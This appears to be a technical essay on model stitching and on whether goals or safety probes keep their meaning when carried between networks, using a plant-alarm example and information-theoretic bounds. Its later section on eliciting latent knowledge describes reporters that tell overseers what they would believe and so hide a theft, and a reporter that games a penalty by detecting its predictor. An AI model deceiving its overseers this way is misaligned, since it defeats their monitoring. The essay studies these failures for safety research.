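# Low stitching loss and the preservation of goal-relevant distinctions between neural networks

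## Stitching two networks and carrying a goal across

Model stitching compares two trained neural networks by joining the early layers of one to the late layers of the other. A small learned function converts the first network's activations into a form that the second network's layers can use. If the joined network does its task about as well as the originals, researchers usually conclude that the two networks hold similar information where they are joined.

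The learned function can also help apply a goal or safety rule written in terms of one network's internal numbers to a different network. The function converts the second network's numbers into the first network's format, and the rule is then applied to the result. Good performance by the joined network doesn't guarantee that the rule still means the same thing after this conversion, and is weaker evidence of it than it seems.

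Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list that a network produces at a given layer for a given input is its *representation* of that input, written h below. It is a vector, often with thousands of coordinates. A *readout* is any function that takes a representation as its input. One readout is the network's own *task head*, the part that turns the representation into the answer the network was built to give. Another is a *probe*, a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a network's representations to detect something, such as whether a statement is true. Two readouts of the same layer may depend on different coordinates.

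### The stitching procedure

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They wanted to know whether two separately trained image networks really differ or only appear to. The procedure has five steps.

1. Take two trained networks and freeze them, so that nothing later alters their weights.
2. Keep the early layers of one, the *front network*, and the late layers of the other, the *end network*.
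3. Insert a *stitching map* T between them. T is a simple function, usually affine, which means a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector.
4. Run training examples through the whole assembly and adjust T, and only T, to reduce the error of the final answer.
5. Measure the average task error on test examples. This is the *stitching loss*.

For an input x, the stitched model computes g_late(T(f_early(x))), where f is the front network and g is the end network. The terms "front" and "end" come from *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025). Other papers use "source" and "target", or "sender" and "receiver".

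In the original experiment, the end network was AlexNet, an image classifier whose first guess is wrong on 43% of ImageNet test photographs. Lenc and Vedaldi tried three front networks, one trained on ImageNet, one on a collection of scenes called Places, and one on a mixture of the two. Connecting a front network directly, with no learned map, gave an error above 99%, because separately trained networks arrange their coordinates differently. With a learned map after the first convolutional layer, all three stitched models matched AlexNet's 43% error. With the map after the fifth layer, the error was 50% for the ImageNet front, 52% for the mixed one and 65% for the Places one. Lenc and Vedaldi took this as a sign that early layers hold generic image codes and later layers are more specific to the task.

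Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned the procedure into a general method for comparing networks' representations. They defined the *stitching penalty* as the stitching loss minus the end network's own loss, so a penalty of zero means the borrowed layers work as well as the original ones. They required T to be simple, because a powerful enough T could learn the task by itself, and a low loss would then not be evidence about the front network. As a check, they stitched in an untrained front network with random weights, and the penalty was high. Stitching together networks that differed only in their random starting weights added at most about 3% error, and stitching networks trained with labels to networks trained without them added at most about 5%.

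In a variant of step 4, some researchers fit T to reproduce the end network's own representation rather than to lower the task error. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) and *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compare the two aims.

Engineers now use stitching to build networks as well as to compare them. In *KLAS*, Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026) join pieces of existing vision networks to get models that need intermediate amounts of computation. These models reach up to 1.21% higher ImageNet accuracy than those from an earlier stitching method at the same amount of computation. Stitching loss is the right measure for this purpose because the stitched network is the product and its task error is what matters to the user. That reasoning doesn't apply to a goal carried through the same map.

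### Carrying a specification

Engineers sometimes replace a system's model of the world, by retraining it or swapping in a better design, while the goal they gave the system still refers to quantities in the old model. Someone then has to translate the goal or rewrite it from scratch. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, named this problem an ontological crisis.

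A modest version of this already occurs with language models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes taking a safety probe from a base model and applying it, unchanged, to the same layer of the model's successors. The experimenters also trained a fresh probe on each successor as a ceiling for comparison. Reusing a probe unchanged requires that both networks have the same number of coordinates at that layer and that the coordinates still mean roughly the same thing. If the new network has a different width or a separate training history, reusing the probe requires a map between the two networks' activations.

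Call the network on whose representations somebody wrote the goal the *old network*, and the one to which the goal should now apply the *new network*. The goal itself is a *specification* U: a readout of the old network's representation that says what is wanted or forbidden. If T maps new representations to old ones, the carried specification is

U_new(h_new) = U(T(h_new)).

The formula applies T to the new representation, then applies U to the result as though the old network had produced it. In stitching terms, the new network is the front and the old network is the end, so T is the map that the five steps above produce.

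The linear case shows what happens inside. Write representations as rows, let T(h) = hP + b, and let U be a linear probe, U(h) = hw + c, where w is a column of weights and c a constant. Then

U(T(h_new)) = (h_new P + b)w + c = h_new(Pw) + (bw + c).

So the old probe w becomes the probe Pw plus a constant. Each entry of Pw is how much the old score changes when the corresponding coordinate of the new representation rises by one unit. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) points out that because the constant is the same for every input, it doesn't change how inputs are ranked, so it doesn't affect any measure of a probe that depends only on ranking. A rule with a threshold, such as "stop if the score exceeds 3", needs the constant to trigger at the right level.

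Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, carried probes between language models in this way. They trained probes on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and applied them to mapped representations from one with 160 million. Averaged over eight classification datasets, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. Probes that read only a few selected features also transferred reasonably well on most of the datasets, but those for the datasets about programming code and about language had to be retrained first.

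### Reading and writing need opposite maps

A probe reads information from a network's representation. To use a *steering vector*, an operator adds it to the representation while the network is running, which pushes the behaviour in some direction, for instance towards answering in German. Moving probes and steering vectors to a new network requires maps in opposite directions. An old probe works in the old coordinates, so one has to map the new network's representation into them, whereas an old steering vector has to be mapped from the old coordinates into the new ones.

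Let this second map be S(h) = hQ + a. Adding a steering vector δ to h before the map changes the result by

(h + δ)Q + a − (hQ + a) = δQ,

and the constant a drops out. The matrix Q is not in general the inverse of P. When the two layers differ in width there is no exact inverse, so the two maps are separate objects with separate errors. Chen and colleagues train them together, with a penalty that encourages each to undo the other. Sadeghi and Becker fit each one independently on neutral text.

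How well a probe transfers between models is a poor guide to how well a steering vector will. Sadeghi and Becker carried directions for truthfulness and sentiment between three language models, which gives twelve combinations of model pair and concept. The carried probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. The carried steering vectors had 44–93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector, and in eleven of the twelve cases they kept a smaller share than the probe did. The comparison is rough because it sets a ranking score against a change in behaviour, and all twelve cases come from the same three models. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than the neutral text, so some of the loss may come from the maps rather than the models. Still, a safety mechanism that both monitors a network and intervenes in it needs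 two maps, each tested separately.

### The task head and the specification

Training adjusts T until the old network's task head gives good answers. The specification U is a different function of the same layer, and training does not use it. T can therefore work well with the task head and still fail with U. This is the main gap in using stitching loss as evidence that a goal has been preserved.

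Bansal and colleagues come close to stating the gap, though they count it as a strength of the method. They write that a low penalty means T can match the two representations "only in the subspace that is relevant" to achieving a low loss. Their example is a representation with a thousand random coordinates added. Measures of geometric similarity would treat the enlarged representation as different, whereas a stitching map can discard the extra coordinates. That is sensible for comparing how two networks do one task, but the map can also discard a coordinate that the task head ignores and U depends on. Bansal and colleagues do acknowledge the method's dependence on the downstream task as a drawback.

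A linear task head responds to some set of directions in the old representation, and a low loss constrains what T does along those directions. This gives the carried specification some protection if w is a combination of them, but if part of w points elsewhere, training does not constrain that part of the carried score.

The same map can carry one direction nearly intact and lose another. Chen and colleagues transferred steering vectors that set the language of the reply from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 9-billion-parameter one. The larger model answered in German 85% of the time with its own German vector and 83% of the time with the transferred one. For Greek, the rates were 87% and 4%. Languages more common in web text tended to transfer better. Stitching loss was not low in this case, since the stitched model's next-word loss was 39% above the larger model's own, and the experiment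 tested writing directions into a model's activations rather than reading them out. Still, the results show that an average over directions can hide large losses in individual ones.

Suppose a network monitors an industrial plant. Out of every 10,000 readings, 9,890 are normal, 100 are harmless alarms, such as a faulty sensor, and 10 are dangerous alarms, such as pressure building up in a sealed vessel. The engineers trained the network to identify which of these three states the plant is in. They then wrote a specification on its representations to shut the plant down on a dangerous alarm and otherwise leave it running.

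A *goal-relevant distinction* is a difference between two situations to which the specification gives different values. The difference between a dangerous and a harmless alarm is goal-relevant, but the difference between a harmless alarm and normal operation is not, even though the task head has to tell those two apart a hundred times in ten thousand readings. *Collapse* occurs when the map sends two situations that the specification distinguishes to the same or nearly the same representation.

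Now the engineers install a new network and use T to carry the specification over to it. Suppose T maps dangerous alarms to the place where the old network put harmless ones. The carried specification then gives both kinds of alarm the same value, so the plant keeps running through every dangerous alarm. The task head still classifies every normal reading and every harmless alarm correctly, and it makes mistakes on only ten readings in ten thousand.

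If the engineers had trained the old network on the coarser task of detecting whether any alarm is sounding, there would be no mistakes. Suppose the old representation has two coordinates, the first equal to 1 during any alarm and the second equal to 1 only during a dangerous one. The head uses the first coordinate and the specification uses the second, so w is the column (0, 1). Suppose also that the new network has the same two coordinates, and that P copies the first and sets the second to zero. The head makes no errors and the stitching loss is zero. But Pw is then (0, 0), so the carried specification gives every state of the plant the same score.

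In that case the new network still distinguishes the two alarms, and a better map could recover the difference. The new network's layer might instead represent both alarms identically. Then every possible T maps them to the same output, and the engineers would have to read from another layer or change the network. The stitching loss is the same in both cases.

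## What a bound on average loss can and cannot rule out

Stitching loss is an average over test cases, so the amount a collapse adds to it depends on how common the affected cases are as well as on how badly the model handles them. Suppose a collapse changes the model's answers only in a set of cases with probability p, and adds D to the loss on each of those cases. The average over all cases then rises by

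(1 − p) × 0 + p × D = pD.

If engineers measure a rise smaller than some tolerance e, they can rule out any collapse with pD above e, but none with pD below e.

If D is one whole mistake per case and e is half a percentage point of error, the bound rules out the map having erased any distinction that the task head needed in more than one case in 200. Tolerances in practice are often wider. A tolerance of 3%, roughly what it takes to pass the pairs that Bansal and colleagues trained from different random starting weights, allows a collapse affecting 300 readings in 10,000, which is thirty times the number of dangerous alarms at the plant.

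The bound also assumes that nothing else changes, but the stitching penalty is a net figure. If the new network's early layers correct ten old mistakes on normal readings, these cancel out ten missed dangerous alarms, and the penalty is zero.

Now let S be the harm done in one case where the carried specification gives the wrong value. (S is a number here, not the map for steering vectors.) The expected harm per case is pS, and S is unrelated to D. D comes from the training loss, which typically penalizes all wrong labels equally, while S depends on what happens in the plant. If p is one in a thousand, error rises by 0.1 percentage points regardless of S, but the expected harm is $1 per reading when S is $1,000 and $100,000 per reading when S is $100 million.

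The average is the right thing to measure for some systems. The post *low stakes alignment* defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. A sealed vessel that could explode does not meet that condition, because a single explosion matters. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* similarly warns that training to maximise average performance can fail to control the probability of rare, very harmful events.

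The share of affected cases can also move away from p, its value in the test data, because a system that acts on the carried goal can change how often those cases come up. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) studies a related problem in reinforcement learning, where a reward model learned from data scores a system's actions. It proves that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees behaviour close to the best available. But a reward model with low error on its data can still lead to behaviour far from the best, mainly because optimising against the model shifts the distribution of cases.

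### The cost of merging the two alarms

The alarm example is simple enough to work out exactly. Two measures of the task head's performance are its error rate and its *log-loss*. Log-loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the head gave to the correct answer, measured in nats. A head that gives the correct answer a probability of 1 has a log-loss of zero, and one that gives it a probability of a half has a log-loss of 0.69 nats.

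Suppose the head has to label all three states of the plant, and T merges the two kinds of alarm. Since 10 of every 110 alarms are dangerous, the best the head can now do on any alarm is to report a probability of 10/11 for harmless and 1/11 for dangerous. Its average log-loss on an alarm is then the entropy

H(1/11) = (1/11) ln 11 + (10/11) ln(11/10) ≈ 0.305 nats.

Alarms make up 0.011 of all readings, so if the head made no errors before, the merge raises the average loss by at least 0.011 × 0.305, or about 0.0034 nats. The error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points, because the head's best option is to answer "harmless" to every alarm. A measured error rate of 2% on 10,000 test readings has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, so the engineers could easily miss the change unless they compare the two models reading by reading.

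If the head only has to detect whether any alarm is sounding, the merge adds exactly zero loss, as in the earlier example with two coordinates. D is zero, so pD is zero for any p, and the loss wouldn't change even if dangerous alarms were half of all readings. Merging dangerous alarms with normal readings, however, would add at least 0.0079 nats under either labelling.

Whether merging inputs increases the loss therefore depends on the loss function as well as the labels. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) shows that a representation can merge inputs without increasing the loss when the same answer is optimal for all of them. The paper gives the example of two inputs whose probabilities of a positive label are 0.55 and 0.95. If the loss counts errors, "positive" is the best answer for both, so a representation can merge them. Under log-loss, the best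 answer for each input is its own probability, so merging them increases the loss.

The same thing can happen with risk. Suppose two kinds of reading are equally common, and one precedes an explosion 1% of the time and the other 40% of the time. "No explosion" is the more likely outcome for both, so merging them leaves accuracy unchanged, but log-loss rises by an average of about 0.14 nats per affected reading. A rule to shut down whenever the risk exceeds 10% depends on the difference between the two readings, and a stitching result that gives only accuracy provides no evidence that the difference was preserved.

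Achieving the best possible log-loss may require very little of the information in the input. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) gives an example in which each input carries 19 bits. The best possible accuracy requires one of them, and the best possible log-loss requires two. A network can also keep the other 17, and many networks do keep more than their task requires, but the loss does not show whether a given network does.

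### The general formula, and the frozen head

Let Z be the new network's representation where the two networks join, T(Z) the mapped representation, and Y the task label. H(Y | Z) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once Z is known. It is also the lowest log-loss that any head could reach from Z. Likewise, H(Y | T(Z)) is the lowest log-loss that any head could reach after the map. The extra loss due to the map, with the best possible head in each case, is

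H(Y | T(Z)) − H(Y | Z) = I(Y; Z | T(Z)).

The right-hand side is the *conditional mutual information*, the amount of information Z adds about Y once T(Z) is known. The equation holds because T(Z) is computed from Z, so knowing both is the same as knowing Z. For the merged alarms, this quantity is about 0.0034 nats if Y has three values and zero if Y is only "alarm" or "no alarm". The formula does not include the specification U.

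Stitching uses a frozen head, which may not be the best one for the mapped representation. An identity from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, separates the two sources of loss. Applied to stitching, it is

log-loss = E[KL(C ‖ R)] + I(Y; Z | T(Z)) + H(Y | Z).

R is the probabilities that the head reports, and C is the true probabilities of the labels given T(Z). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra log-loss from reporting R when C is correct, and E is the average over cases. The first term is the extra loss from a badly fitted head, the second is the information lost through the map, and the third is the loss that would remain even with the best map and head.

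Suppose T puts dangerous alarms where the old network put harmless ones, and the frozen head gives "dangerous" a probability of one in a thousand there. The loss on each dangerous alarm is then ln 1000, about 6.9 nats, and the average rises by 0.0069 nats, twice the minimum. An overconfident frozen head therefore makes the collapse easier to detect. Training T can counteract this by moving the merged alarms to a point where the head's probability of "dangerous" is closer to 1/11, if an affine map can reach such a point.

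Recalibration, which refits the head's probabilities afterwards, can remove the first term but not the second. *Beyond calibration* (2022) makes the same split for neural networks and calls the second kind of loss *grouping loss*. After recalibration, the head would report a one-in-eleven chance of danger on every alarm. That figure is correct on average, but a rule that shuts the plant down at a 5% risk would now do so for all 110 alarms, and a rule set at 50% would do so for none.

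A small information loss puts some limit on harm, provided the harm depends on the same label Y. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) generalises an earlier bound based on mutual information. For a loss between 0 and S, the earlier bound implies that the lowest achievable average loss rises by at most S × √(I/2), where I is the conditional mutual information in nats. With I = 0.0034, the limit is 0.041 × S. The actual expected harm if the plant keeps running through every dangerous alarm is 0.001 × S. The bound is therefore loose here, and it grows in proportion to S.

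"Lowest achievable" assumes that someone redesigns the decision rule for the new representation, for example by shutting down on every alarm, but a specification carried over unchanged gets no such redesign. Also, if Y is only "alarm or no alarm", then I is zero, but the bound does not apply to the harm from a missed dangerous alarm because that harm isn't a function of Y.

A guarantee for every possible goal would need much more than a low loss on one task. *Le Cam meets LeCun* (2014) sets out the relevant result, the Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem. Under this theorem, one source of information about an unknown state is at least as good as another for every loss function if and only if the second can be produced from the first, possibly with added randomness. T(Z) would therefore be as good as Z for every goal about the plant only if everything that Z reveals about the plant's state could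 be regenerated from T(Z).

### How many test cases are needed

A test set can reveal the collapse only if it contains a dangerous alarm. The chance that n independent readings include none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With p = 0.001, the engineers need about 3,000 readings for a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous alarm. With 1,000 readings, they have a 37% chance of seeing none. Alarms from one incident tend to arrive together, so 3,000 consecutive readings are less likely to include a dangerous alarm than 3,000 independent ones.

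Medical researchers use this rule for rare side effects. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives it in the other direction. If none of n patients has the side effect, the 95% upper limit on its rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or close to 3/n. The trial protocol *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation* uses a known reaction rate of 0.079% to calculate that about 3,800 participants are needed for a 95% chance of at least one reaction. The investigators plan to recruit 20,000, partly to estimate the rate more precisely.

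One dangerous alarm is also a weak test. By the same rule, if the plant handled 30 dangerous alarms without a miss, the engineers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in ten. Collecting 30 takes about 30,000 ordinary readings. Lowering the limit to one in a hundred takes 300 dangerous alarms and about 300,000 readings, unless the engineers simulate dangerous conditions or pick such cases out of old records. Failures much rarer than this require other methods, such as searching for them directly.

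When a study finds no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. In the plant, the equivalent question is whether the test distinguishes the two alarms. If the labels are only "alarm" and "no alarm", even a million readings would reveal nothing about how the two alarms differ.

### Stitching as usable information

The formula above compares one representation with its own mapped version. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use the same quantity to compare two networks. They call representations Z₁ and Z₂ *functionally similar* with respect to a task Y if

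I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0,

which means that each contains all the information about Y that the other contains. On this definition, two representations are never simply similar. They are similar for a given task, and may differ in any way that the task ignores.

Almudévar and Ortega call Z₁ *perfectly stitchable* into Z₂ if some stitching map lets Z₂'s task head achieve as low an average log-loss with input from Z₁ as with its own input. They argue that two representations are functionally similar exactly when each is perfectly stitchable into the other. This assumes that each head is the best possible one for its own representation and that the stitching maps can approximate any function. In ordinary stitching, either assumption may fail, because the head is whatever training produced and the map is affine.

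The step from stitchability to similarity also has a gap. The proof shows that Z₁ allows at least as low a loss as Z₂, but it doesn't follow that Z₂ has nothing to add to Z₁, as the proof concludes. Suppose high and low pressure are equally common, and two pressure gauges each give the wrong reading 10% of the time, independently of each other. One network receives only the first gauge's reading, and the other receives only the second's. Both have a log-loss of about 0.33 nats, and each can be stitched into the other without increasing the loss. But a head that received both readings could reach about 0.18 nats, so each network has information about the pressure that the other lacks.

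A zero penalty in both directions is therefore weaker evidence than the claimed equivalence suggests, even about the task label. The inference is still valid when one representation is a function of the other, as T(Z) is of Z, so the formula for how much a collapse increases the loss remains correct.

Almudévar and Ortega give a second version that fits practice better. It uses *usable information*, which is the information that a restricted family of predictors can extract from a representation. Their family consists of Z₂'s frozen head, alone or preceded by an allowed stitching map. The usable information about Y that Z₂ adds to Z₁ then equals the stitching penalty, or zero if the stitched model outperforms the original. This requires neither an ideal head nor an all-powerful map, but it is nearly true by definition, because the family contains no other readout. A result of zero means that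 this head loses nothing, but it doesn't cover U, which isn't in the family.

Stitching can succeed in one direction and fail in the other because a map can discard information but can't create it. For example, a layer is itself a perfect map from its input to its output, but if it discards information, there may be no map back. Similarly, if the old network separates the three states of the plant and the new one merges the two alarms, there need be no penalty with the old network in front and the new one at the end, but with the new one in front, the penalty on the three-state task is at least 0.0034 nats. Carrying a specification puts the new network in front, so a good result with the old network in front doesn't show that the specification will carry over.

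Almudévar and Ortega trained maps in both directions between 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. The two directions differed little for most pairs, but differed greatly for a substantial minority. Each pair came from models of the same broad type, and none of the models were transformers, the design behind current language models.

Their most useful result for specifications is that if two representations are functionally similar for a detailed task, they are also similar for any coarser task whose labels can be computed from the detailed ones. "Dangerous or not" is a coarser version of the three-state label, so exact similarity on the three states would guarantee similarity on it, at least for a new readout fitted to the mapped representation. Similarity on the coarser task doesn't guarantee similarity on the detailed one. Almudévar and Ortega tested the result on CIFAR-100,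 a set of small photographs in 100 classes that form 20 broader groups. Using the same trained networks for both tasks, they found that similarity scores for the 20 groups were, with rare exceptions, at least as high as those for the 100 classes. Engineers can therefore get a better stitching score by choosing a coarser task.

### Giving rare and costly cases more weight

The problem with pD is that p is small, so the obvious remedy is to increase p. *Reweighting* does this by counting some cases more heavily than their frequency warrants, or by adding more of them to the data. If each of the three plant states makes up a third of the weighted data, merging the two alarms raises the average loss by at least (2/3) × ln 2, or about 0.46 nats, compared with 0.0034 before reweighting. It also lowers accuracy by a third. The engineers can use the same weights when they train T, so that training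 strongly penalizes merging the alarms.

*Worst-group loss* removes p from the calculation. The engineers divide the cases into groups, calculate the average loss in each, and report the highest. If the loss rises by less than e in every group, no collapse can have added more than e to any group's average loss, however rare the group is. Each group must still contain enough cases to estimate its average.

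A *stake-weighted loss* multiplies the loss on each case by the harm a mistake there would cause. A collapse then raises the average by pSD, so a small measured rise bounds harm as well as errors. But the estimate is noisy. In 3,000 readings the engineers can expect about three dangerous alarms, and if those carry 10,000 times the weight of other cases, one more or one fewer changes the result by about a third.

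None of these methods helps while the head only has to report whether an alarm is sounding, because D is then zero and multiplying it by a larger weight still gives zero. The engineers would have to label the two alarms separately first, or use a loss that depends on the specification's output.

The engineers also have to know which distinctions to label. They know about dangerous alarms because they wrote the rule about them, but a trained probe used as a specification can depend on differences that nobody has written down. Suppose that 2% of dangerous alarms come from a slow build-up of pressure, and the old probe catches them because its training examples happened to include a few. If the map merges slow build-ups with harmless alarms, the error rate for dangerous alarms rises by only two percentage points. The error rate for slow build-ups is 100%, but the engineers can't measure it because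 nobody recorded which alarms were slow build-ups.

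## Theory of translations that fit the same data

Bigger test sets and heavier weights make rare mistakes easier to see, but only if the mistakes show up as wrong answers somewhere in the data. Two translations can give the same answers on every observed case and still assign different values to the same situation. The choice between them then depends on something other than the data, such as how training started or what form of map the engineers allowed.

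Suppose, for example, that the map is linear. In the product hP, row 7 of P multiplies coordinate 7 of the new representation. If that coordinate was zero in every reading the engineers used to fit the map, row 7 never affected an answer, so any numbers in it fit equally well. If coordinate 7 first becomes active during a kind of leak the plant has never had, the carried specification's response to the leak will depend on whatever numbers training left in row 7. Readings from a few such leaks might fix this, but in some cases no amount of data would help.

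### Matching two models by their predictions

In his paper on ontological crises, de Blanc proposes translating a goal between two models of the world by comparing what they predict. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. At every step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new hidden state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and it produces a sensor reading with probabilities that depend on its current state. A model therefore consists of one matrix of transition probabilities per action and one matrix of reading probabilities. The two models share the same actions and sensors because the agent keeps these when it changes models.

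M_old and M_new are the transition matrices of a given action, and A_old and A_new are the reading matrices. Each column corresponds to one state. The method has five steps.

1. Let φ be a matrix that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and let ψ do the reverse.
2. For each action, translate a new state into the old model, apply the action there and translate back. The result, ψ M_old φ, should be close to M_new. Likewise, φ M_new ψ should be close to M_old.
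3. Compare the predicted readings in the same way: A_old φ should be close to A_new, and A_new ψ to A_old.
4. Add up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the matching columns, and adjust φ and ψ to make the total as small as possible.
5. Give each new state the average old utility under φ.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. A simple search from ten random starting points found several local optima. The best one matched the ends to the ends and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old middle positions. Translated through this match, the goal was still to stand at the right-hand end.

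The total in step 4 does not weight states by how often they occur. A state that the agent visits once in a million steps has its own column, and a bad match there adds as much to the total as a bad match anywhere else. The method therefore avoids the weakness that stitching loss has from averaging over cases, but it requires complete models of both worlds, and de Blanc notes that it isn't tractable for large ones.

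De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of the states. This creates another weakness: if some rearrangement of the states leaves every transition and reading unchanged, the method gives no basis for choosing between φ and φ followed by that rearrangement. The corridor has no such symmetry, because the sensors and the direction of movement distinguish left from right.

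Now consider a coin in a closed box. A machine shakes the box at every step, and the coin turns over with probability 0.1. The sensor shows only the box. The old and new models both have two states, with

M = (0.9 0.1; 0.1 0.9) and A = (1 1),

where the semicolon separates the rows. The old states are heads and tails, and the goal is heads, so U = (1, 0). One candidate for φ is the identity matrix I, which matches each state to its counterpart. Another is the swap S = (0 1; 1 0). Since SMS = M and AS = A, both candidates have a total divergence of exactly zero. But UI = (1, 0) and US = (0, 1), so under the swap the agent tries to keep the coin on tails. Watching the closed box for a century wouldn't help, because the two translations agree about every reading it will ever produce.

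The swap keeps the two states apart but reverses their values. A φ that collapses the distinction by turning both new states into a half-and-half mixture can also have zero divergence. This happens if the machine shakes so hard that heads and tails are equally likely after every step. The carried utility is then 0.5 whatever the coin does.

Letting the agent open the lid and see the coin breaks the symmetry. The swap then predicts tails where the new model predicts heads, so its divergence is no longer zero. De Blanc's method thus preserves a distinction, however rare, if the models predict that some action would reveal it, but it can't preserve one that affects only the goal.

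### Two reporters with the same training loss

Another remedy for the coin is to have someone label a few cases as heads or tails, but people can only label what they can tell apart. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines the consequences of this limit.

Their example is a vault that holds a diamond. A network called the *predictor* receives camera footage and a plan for the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The owners attach a second head, the *reporter*, to the predictor's internal representation and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The reporter therefore translates the predictor's representation into human terms. The owners train it on situations simple enough that people are sure of the answer.

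To make the analysis definite, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a large network of variables linked by probabilities, and that people reason with another network of their own. Two reporters then fit the training data:

- The *direct translator* computes each human variable from the predictor's variables. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond by looking through the points.
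- The *human simulator* takes only the footage and the plan of action from the predictor, and works out what a person would believe after watching.

The person's belief is correct in every training case, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Their answers differ if a thief puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. The direct translator reports the theft, and the human simulator reports that all is well. If people make mistakes in the training labels, the simulator fits better because it reproduces the mistakes.

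The labelled data contains no examples that distinguish a safe diamond from a well-hidden theft, because people can't reliably label cases in which they would be fooled. The reweighting methods that help with dangerous alarms can't help here, because they need at least a few such examples to reweight.

### Penalties that might favour the translator

Since the answers don't separate the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues look for other properties that do. They add a penalty to the training loss and then try to imagine a predictor for which the penalty would still select the simulator. This is a worst-case standard, so a penalty that has a counterexample might still work on a typical network.

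A penalty on complexity would favor the simulator over the translator if the predictor were sufficiently alien, because simulating a person would then be simpler. The penalty seems promising because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the translator needs only definitions of the relevant concepts. But the translator grows with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends only on people. To count the people in a room, a translator might have to work upwards from rigid bodies, molecules, atoms or fields.

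Penalising computation works somewhat better. The predictor has already computed what happened, so the translator can look it up, while the simulator must infer it again from the footage. But if the predictor has 10^13 variables, looking things up could take a lot of computation, and the simulator needs less if the training questions require only easy reasoning. Harder questions help only if the translator can answer them with less computation than the simulator, and some, such as those that depend on breaking a code, would be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a clever choice of questions could give the translator a lasting advantage.

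They also consider penalising a reporter for reading variables that the predictor computes late, such as the finished footage. A translator doesn't need them, because it can read off the theft as soon as the predictor has worked it out. The counterexample is a thief who first tampers with the camera, then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the tampering has worked, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be stolen is not yet determined. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either the truth or the human belief will answer that the diamond is safe.

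Another possible penalty applies to reporters that work with many predictors. A simulator works with any predictor that produces footage, whereas a translator works with only one, because it relies on what that predictor's particular variables mean. But a simulator can escape the penalty by checking which predictor it is attached to and answering nonsense if it is the wrong one. This check is simple when the predictor is easy to describe, as a physics simulation is if its countless particles all follow the same few laws.

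The last proposal compares answers across cases. Suppose two burglaries are nearly identical, except that the tampering is visible in one and hidden in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the visible case looks suspicious. To pass such checks, a dishonest reporter has to give consistent answers across many inputs without knowing which ones people will compare, and telling the truth might take less work. The counterexample is a reporter that aims directly at looking consistent. The work this takes depends mostly on how people check, so with a large enough predictor it could still be less than the work of translating. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight". Consistency checks would not help with the coin anyway, because a reporter that always swaps heads and tails is consistent.

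Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a later suggestion to reward reporters whose answers vary more or respond more to changes in the predictor's state. A simulator ignores most of that state, so its answers should vary less. But a reporter can use the state as a random seed to pick one of the stories a person would find compatible with the footage. Its answers then vary a lot, and they are still only guesses.

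None of this shows that the problem is unsolvable. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%, and the three authors doubted by the end that they had found any fundamental obstacle. Researchers have also begun experiments on real networks. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) assumes that a model knows the truth but may not report it, and uses probes to look for activation patterns that track the truth even when the output is false. Success there is evidence about the models and questions tested, but nobody can check a probe's answer about whether an undetectable theft has occurred.

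### When equal outputs fix the representation

Under some assumptions, only one translation fits the data. For a common type of network, two models that agree exactly on the probability of every answer must have nearly the same final representation. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews this result and then examines how much of it still holds when the models agree only approximately.

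In these networks the final layer gives an input x a representation h(x) with m coordinates, and each possible answer y has its own vector v(y). The probability of y is

p(y | x) = exp(h(x)·v(y)) / Σ exp(h(x)·v(y′)),

where the sum runs over all the answers y′. Ordinary classifiers and language models such as GPT-2 have this form. Suppose two such models give the same probability to every answer for every input, and suppose the differences between the representations, and between the answer vectors, span all m dimensions. The second condition is called *diversity*. Then h(x) = Bh′(x) for some invertible matrix B, so a linear map translates one representation into the other without loss.

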